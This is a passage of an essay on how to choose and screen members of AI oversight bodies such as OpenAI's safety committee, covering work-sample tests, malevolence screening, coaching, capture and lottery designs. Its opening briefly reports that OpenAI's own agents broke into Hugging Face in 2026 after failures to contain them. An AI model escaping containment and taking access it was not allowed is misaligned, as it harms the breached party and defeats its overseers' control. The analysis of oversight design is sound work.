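The 2025 agreements partly addressed this. Kolter may observe every meeting of the company's board and must receive all the information its directors get. But the directors depend on managers for that information, and the managers may not know either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in question on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. It isn't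 publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents.

The committee's members are part-time and have no publicly known staff of their own. Hiring a few full-time investigators who could read the company's internal reports would probably improve the committee's decisions more than replacing an average member with an excellent one.

Selectors can choose only from people willing to serve, and the outcome in 2023 may affect who is willing. Three of the four directors who confronted the chief executive lost their seats within a week. Some people will decline a similar post because they expect to lose such a confrontation, and others will accept because they don't expect to have one. Christiano's case suggests that critics will still join.

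### Missing records

Testing any of these ideas requires a record of what members decided and why. The public knows of the OpenAI committee's two formal requests for delay only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reports the reason OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Scoring members' judgment would also require a record of what each member thought before the decision.

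Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee doesn't yet meet that standard. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include in it when and how the committee used its powers.

Even a complete list of votes would take years to show which members have better judgment. If one member is right 70% of the time and another 60%, as in the earlier example, each would need to make about 120 decisions for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, assuming that someone could tell which decisions were right. At ten grave decisions a year, that would take twelve years, while Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms.

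Written forecasts would build up much faster. Before each release, members could privately record the probability of six events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether outside testers will break the safeguards or whether the company will have to withdraw a feature. After twenty releases, each member would have made 120 forecasts, about as many as the average volunteer in the Good Judgment Project. The committee could keep the forecasts sealed until they would no longer help attackers or competitors.

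These records would have gaps wherever the committee blocked a release, and members might skew their forecasts to justify their votes. But OpenAI could start collecting them at the next release without changing its appointment rules, and whoever appoints the next member could compare a candidate's test scores with them.

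## A temperament screen for an AI oversight body: design, gaming and capture

Suppose a legislature creates a nine-person board that can delay the release of an AI model, and 90 qualified people apply. Whoever fills the seats has to decide what counts as good judgment, which traits to look for, how to measure them, who scores the candidates and where to set the cutoff.

### What the board should be good at

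Because a decision to delay depends on values as well as on the estimated risk, the legislature should write the threshold into the law, for example by requiring a delay whenever the board puts the chance of a serious incident above 2%. Screening can then select people who estimate risk well, ask for missing evidence and apply the rule even against the wishes of powerful people.

Even the estimate has no agreed correct answer. Developers may support a release with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast, because they cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Assessors who give marks for following the developer's argument would penalize a candidate who thinks it addresses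 the wrong danger, and that candidate might be the best of the 90.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, come closest to a usable standard. They propose testing whether the person who decides on a release understands the safety case, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The person has to explain each of these, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

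The group worked through a scenario in which a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write its product code, and devised tests for each of the four subjects and five abilities. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions. They would mostly measure competence. But challenging an argument, changing one's mind and admitting ignorance also depend on temperament, and the tests would require candidates to do these things rather than claim to do them.

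### Traits, measures and scorers

The board needs people who read the whole file, revise their view when the evidence changes, and keep objecting when everyone else wants to finish. Few people have all of these traits, and the last one can make a person hard to work with. The selectors could look for the traits across the nine seats instead of in each member. Several patient readers and two people who enjoy an argument might do better than nine people with the same balanced profile.

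In hiring research, work samples have a higher validity (0.33) than conscientiousness questionnaires (0.13 to 0.15), which applicants have a reason to fake. The work sample here could be the exercise suggested earlier, held in a supervised room, in which candidates review an old release file and get a worrying test result halfway through. Each candidate would then give a probability of harm, a decision and a short oral defense. Assessors could finish by asking what evidence would change the candidate's mind.

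Three assessors could score each transcript separately without seeing the name. If half of the variation in one assessor's scores is noise, averaging three assessors' scores reduces that share to a quarter, provided that they don't confer or share the same prejudices. A language model would be cheaper, but the best ones come from the companies that the board would oversee.

Ranking the candidates and taking the top nine is the simplest selection rule, but it would seat some people and reject others who are nearly equal. With a validity of 0.33, the candidate ranked ninth would have better judgment than the one ranked fifteenth only about 53% of the time. Anyone able to change a few marks could also decide who gets a seat.

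### Why the board cannot validate its own screen

To find out whether the screen worked, researchers would correlate members' scores with some later measure of their judgment. Psychologists usually want a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. They also limit the chance of a false discovery to 5%. The number of people they need follows from the size of the correlation:

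1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which sampling error is nearly constant, using the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For *r* = 0.2 this gives 0.2027.
2. Add the two cutoffs from the bell curve, 1.96 for the 5% limit and 0.84 for the 80% power, to get 2.80.
3. Divide, square and add 3: (2.80 / 0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 194.

Reaching that sample would take 22 boards of nine. A country with one board, whose members all served the same three-year term, would need 66 years to collect the data. Brydges (2019), in *Effect Size Guidelines, Sample Size Calculations, and Statistical Power in Gerontology*, gives 193 people for the same case, and 258 for 90% power.

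A correlation of 0.2 is not a pessimistic assumption. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, which covers ten journals, found a median of 0.17. Range restriction and noisy measures of judgment would also hide part of the true correlation:

| Situation | Correlation that researchers would see | People needed | Boards of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True *r* of 0.3, measured perfectly | 0.30 | 84 | 10 |
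| True *r* of 0.2, measured perfectly | 0.20 | 194 | 22 |
| True *r* of 0.2, half the variation in the judgment measure is noise | 0.14 | 390 | 44 |
| True *r* of 0.2, only the top tenth of candidates admitted | 0.08 | 1,115 | 124 |

According to a *Power Table for Correlation* written for psychology students, researchers studying a single board could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.8 or higher. No temperament test comes close to that. A government that announces after one term that its screen has or hasn't worked will be basing that claim on chance results.

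### Testing it on other people

One substitute is to test the screen on a larger group that does related work, such as members of drug approval panels, research ethics committees and nuclear safety reviews. A study could easily recruit 200 of them and ask colleagues to rate them. But a screen's validity varies between workplaces even for ordinary jobs, and few of these people have had to stop a product on which a company's valuation depends.

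Researchers could instead ask a few hundred volunteers to decide on old release files whose outcomes are known, but each volunteer would need to judge many files. Suppose people are right 65% of the time on average, and their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 20 files each, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so less than a fifth of the variance would reflect real differences between people. With 100 files each, the share would rise to about half. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would provide more information per file. However, the developers hold the files, and outcomes are known only for models that were released, so the test couldn't show who was right to delay.

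Forecasting records are easier to collect, but for this board they have an awkward weakness. In the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the subject experts did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the scores that AI models later achieved on standard tests:

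| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by the widest margin and, unlike machine learning researchers, had not improved their forecasts by the second year. A board that chose members by their general forecasting records in 2022 would have favored the group that most underestimated AI progress. The obvious fix is to score candidates on questions about AI and keep scoring them after they join the board.

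### Screening for malevolent traits

Some researchers care more about keeping dangerous people out of power than about finding good judges. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) proposes that psychologists develop tests of malevolence that people cannot manipulate, and that institutions use them on heads of government and chief executives. It defines malevolence as strongly elevated levels of at least some of four overlapping traits known as the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for power or gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism.

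In "Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors", David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that Hitler, Mao and Stalin all had dark traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, and that dictators like them caused some of history's worst catastrophes. They also argued that people with these traits take more risks, so one who ran an advanced AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. They called the evidence for several of these links fairly weak, and noted that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

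Existing tests are inadequate because most are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy also comes from studying prisoners, whereas the people Althaus and Baumann worry about have enough self-control to stay out of prison. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, also says that no manipulation-proof test exists and that self-reports are nearly useless for high-stakes selection.

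The essay also cites a meta-analysis of 16 samples of adults, which put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% across all kinds of test, 1.2% on a strict clinical checklist, and 12.9% in samples of managers, executives and other professionals. The table shows how a test would perform if it caught 80% of people with psychopathy and wrongly flagged 16% of everyone else, the same rates as the hypothetical polygraph on its sensitive setting.

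| Share of candidates with the trait | Chance that nine random members include at least one | The same chance after the test | Share of flagged people who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 4.5% | 34% | 10% | 19% |
| 12.9% | 71% | 27% | 43% |

Such a test would do some good. In the middle row, it would flag about 17 of the 90 applicants, 14 of them wrongly, and still leave 73 people for nine seats.

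The value of a temperament screen depends on what a member it would have excluded could do. On a board of nine that decides by majority, that person has one vote. They could leak, bully or trade favors, but they could not release a model alone. A chief executive faces no such limit, so the screen would be more valuable for the people the board oversees than for the board, though those people have little reason to volunteer for it.

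### The argument over measurement

*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, a 2024 post, argued that measuring malevolence had received little attention and that researchers could make progress quickly. A psychologist whose doctorate was on reducing dishonest answers in this kind of test replied that personality and personnel psychologists had worked on the subject for years. The larger objection was that measures that are hard to game are usually much noisier than questionnaires, so questionnaires tend to predict individuals' behavior better even though people distort their answers.

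In the same discussion, Clare Diane conceded that self-reports were worse than useless for screening, but argued that bodily responses deserved more research. Most people's pupils widen within about two seconds of seeing something distressing, and nobody can directly control the muscles involved. In a study of men in British psychiatric hospitals, the pupils of 25 men with high scores on the interpersonal side of psychopathy widened less at negative images than those of 27 men with low scores. A study of 73 prisoners found weak correlations in the same direction. Clare Diane calls both results too small to be useful on their own and suggests combining several measures whose errors are unrelated.

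The psychologist's argument is stronger for any board that has to choose members soon. A pupil test that nobody can fake but that barely separates 25 patients from 27 others will not identify one dangerous person among 90 professionals. The participants were also men whom the courts or hospitals had already identified, a group that Althaus and Baumann think is unrepresentative. Clare Diane's case for more research still holds, because a test for a few very powerful posts could be worth having even if it were expensive and impossible to use widely.

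### Character or incentives

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that screening for character is the best use of effort. In a 2024 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he discussed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, whom he had trusted. He had heard that FTX had no board. From research on white-collar crime, he concluded that the typical fraudster is successful and admired, and that asking whether a company has a board would have predicted trouble better than asking who seemed to have bad character. He applied the same reasoning to AI companies, where he thinks oversight and incentives matter more than having good people in charge.

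The evidence from admired fraudsters is weaker than it seems, because it may mean that their characters were ordinary or only that their admirers judged character badly. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that the risk of wrongdoing is character multiplied by incentives, and that some people might be five or ten times as likely as others to commit fraud in the same position. MacAskill thought this was probably true but doubted that anyone could measure the difference.

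Greenberg's numbers allow a rough calculation. If 4.5% of people are ten times as likely as the rest to commit fraud, replacing all of them with ordinary people would reduce fraud by about 29%. If they are five times as likely, the reduction is about 15%. So even a perfect screen would leave most fraud in place, while an audit that halved everyone's opportunity to commit fraud would halve it. A real screen would do less because it would miss some dangerous people.

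Clare Diane objects that nobody has to choose between the two. She quotes a review of nonprofit scandals which found that all the preventive tactics researchers had studied, such as audits and internal controls, were "aimed at the organizational level". That is a reason to study individuals more, but it doesn't show that screening them would work.

If risk is character times incentives, screening is worth most where the incentives are worst. The board can improve oversight of an AI company's employees but has no comparable overseer itself. Its members could sell a vote or leak a file with little chance of discovery, so their character matters more. Even so, a legislature can reduce the risk considerably with ordinary rules, such as requiring the board to publish its votes with reasons, making members sell their shares in AI companies, and barring them from jobs there for some years after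 they leave the board.

### How candidates could game it

An AI company that wants a friendly board member can pay to coach a candidate. If nobody else is coached, coaching that raises a candidate's work-sample score by one standard deviation increases their chance of placing in the top tenth from 10% to 39%. Selectors could reduce this advantage by publishing good, free practice materials. Some preparation, such as learning to read a safety case, would also make candidates better at the job, but learning which phrases assessors like would not.

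A leaked test is a worse problem because one candidate could arrive with a finished answer. Rotating a few secret files would not help for long, since candidates talk and several staff handle every file. The assessors might do better to publish fifty old files and draw one on the day. Anyone who studied all fifty would have done much of the reading that the post demands. The assessors would keep only the late test result secret and could write a new one for each sitting.

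Barrett and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce documents that look coherent even when nobody involved understands the subject. This applies to application essays too, so a memo that candidates write at home shows almost nothing about them. But members would probably use AI tools in the job, so a test without any would be unrealistic. Candidates could instead prepare a memo with a supplied model and then defend it aloud without the model.

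Candidates can also choose referees who will praise them. Althaus and Baumann point out that a malevolent person may have charmed former colleagues, or may bribe them to lie. Suppose one former colleague in five would give a serious warning. Two referees picked by the candidate will give none, but if investigators draw ten colleagues at random from old staff lists, at least one will give a warning 89% of the time. Random selection works less well when the candidate is still powerful, because, as Clare Diane notes, colleagues may hold back if they think the person could guess who had spoken and retaliate.

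### How interested parties could capture it

Capture can bias the choice of all nine members, whereas a candidate who games the screen takes only one seat. The easiest way to capture the screen is to influence who appoints the assessors. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a release decision, and many of them have worked for a developer, hold its shares or hope to work there. Barring all of them would leave assessors who know too little, but admitting all of them would let the industry choose its own inspectors. Drawing three assessors by lot on the morning of the test, from a long list compiled by several institutions, would at least make them hard to lobby, as it did with the Army's generals.

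A subtler way to capture the screen is to change what counts as a sound temperament. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly 40% of respondents saw a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. It also reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Even in good faith, assessors from one part of the field would find a candidate who puts the risk at 15% alarmist, while assessors from another would find the same figure ordinary.

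A small scoring bias is enough to change the board's makeup. Suppose that half the candidates lean toward delay and half toward release, and both groups are equally accurate. The scoring guide penalizes signs of "alarmism", which lowers the scores of those who lean toward delay by half a standard deviation on average. If the top-scoring tenth of candidates get seats, about 71% of the seats will go to those who lean toward release, and they will have a majority about nine times out of ten. Every member will have passed the same test, so the losing side will have trouble pointing to anything improper.

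Campaigners who wrote the guide could bias it the other way by describing ambition as recklessness, and so fill the board with people who delay everything. Althaus and Baumann saw a more extreme version of this danger in their own proposal, since a government with a trusted test of malevolence might falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths.

One defense is to balance the files. If half describe models that proved dangerous and half describe models that proved harmless, a candidate who always delays or always releases will get half of them wrong. Scoring the two halves separately would also show whether high scorers differ from the rest in accuracy or only in how readily they delay a release. The legislature could publish these figures for all 90 candidates without naming anyone. This defense works only where the outcome is known, so it doesn't protect marks for style, tone or "balance",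 and those should be few.

### Sameness and secrecy

Even a screen that nobody games or captures can do harm by making members alike. If nine members each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and selecting members who are each right 75% of the time would raise that only to 75%. Real members' errors are never independent, because they read the same file and hear the same briefing, but a board that recruits only people who think alike gives up some of the advantage of having nine members. Able people can make the same mistake, as the superforecasters did when AI progress surprised them.

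The screen also needs secrecy, which conflicts with fairness to those it turns away. Publishing the scoring guide lets candidates prepare for it, but rejected candidates cannot contest a guide they have never seen, as critics of Italy's judicial test complain. This conflict is easier to resolve for a work sample than for a personality questionnaire. After each round, the selectors could publish the late test results and the scoring guide, give each candidate their own transcript and marks, and let a fresh panel rescore the transcript on appeal. They would then use new material in the next round. A personality questionnaire loses most of its value once people know the scoring, so its owner has a reason to keep it secret permanently.

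The conflict is sharpest with covert tests. Police forces sometimes stage situations to see whether officers will take a bribe, and Clare Diane lists this among the few methods that are hard to manipulate. An undercover agent could offer a shortlisted candidate money for an early look at a file. This would test integrity well, but candidates could not prepare for it or dispute it beforehand, and board members who suspected that any caller might be an inspector would struggle to talk frankly with outsiders.

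A test that gives people a label such as "malevolent" should meet a higher standard of openness than one that gives a score out of 100, because the cutoffs on such scales are largely arbitrary and the label can end a career. *Reimagining malevolence* reports a suggestion that researchers use less loaded terms. That would make the results kinder and perhaps more accurate, because assessors may hesitate to record a warning sign if it amounts to calling somebody evil.

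### Four designs for the nine seats

The legislature could use no formal screen, screen out candidates based on their conduct records, select the best on a work sample, or draw lots among those who score well enough on it. The table is based on an assumed pool of 90 candidates and assumed validities of 0.33 for the work sample and 0.2 for the conduct check. For the lottery, the nine members are assumed to come from the top thirty on the work sample.

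| Design | Gain in average judgment (standard deviations) | Seat chance of a candidate whom coaching lifts by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No formal screen | 0 to 0.33 | No test to coach for |
| Screening out the worst tenth on conduct | 0.04 | No test to coach for |
| Selecting in the top nine on a work sample | 0.58 | 39% |
| Lot among the top thirty | 0.36 | 21% |

Appointers can still select for temperament without a formal screen, because they learn something from talking informally with candidates. If they did as well as interviewers in ordinary hiring (a validity of 0.19), they would gain up to 0.33. They can also weigh public records, such as the one Christiano built before he joined OpenAI's committee. This design fails when the appointers want a particular result or know only people like themselves, and these failures are hard to detect because there are no scores to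 check.

A conduct check is worth having because it can prevent a rare disaster. It fails for applicants whose previous employers kept no records, and more seriously for those who have challenged their bosses, since a complaint against them may have come from the boss they challenged. An investigator who counts complaints without reading them would screen out some of the candidates most likely to stand up to an AI company.

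The work sample has the highest expected gain and the best evidence of the four, but that evidence comes from ordinary jobs. If its validity for release decisions were 0.21, the level that work samples exceed in nine workplaces out of ten, the gain would fall to 0.37. The validity could be even lower, and nobody would find out for decades. The design also fails if someone captures the scoring guide, or if one sponsor coaches several people well enough to put them at the top of the list. Five such people would hold a majority of the nine seats.

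Under the lottery, the same five people would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of all being drawn, and on average they would take one or two seats. The lottery would lower the board's judgment by 0.22 standard deviations if the work sample is as valid as in hiring, and by less if it isn't. But the draw doesn't help if someone already controls the shortlist. If 18 of the 30 people on it were friendly to the industry, those 18 would win a majority of the board about 77% of the time. The design could also fail if the most capable people refused to spend weeks preparing for a 30% chance of a seat.

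A board that can hold back a product worth billions of dollars is an obvious target, so the protection is worth more than the lost 0.22. Its legislature should check conduct first, set a pass mark on a work sample, and draw lots among those who pass, with several institutions sharing control of the shortlist. Few people would pay to coach a candidate for a panel that only gives advice, so taking the top scorers makes more sense there.
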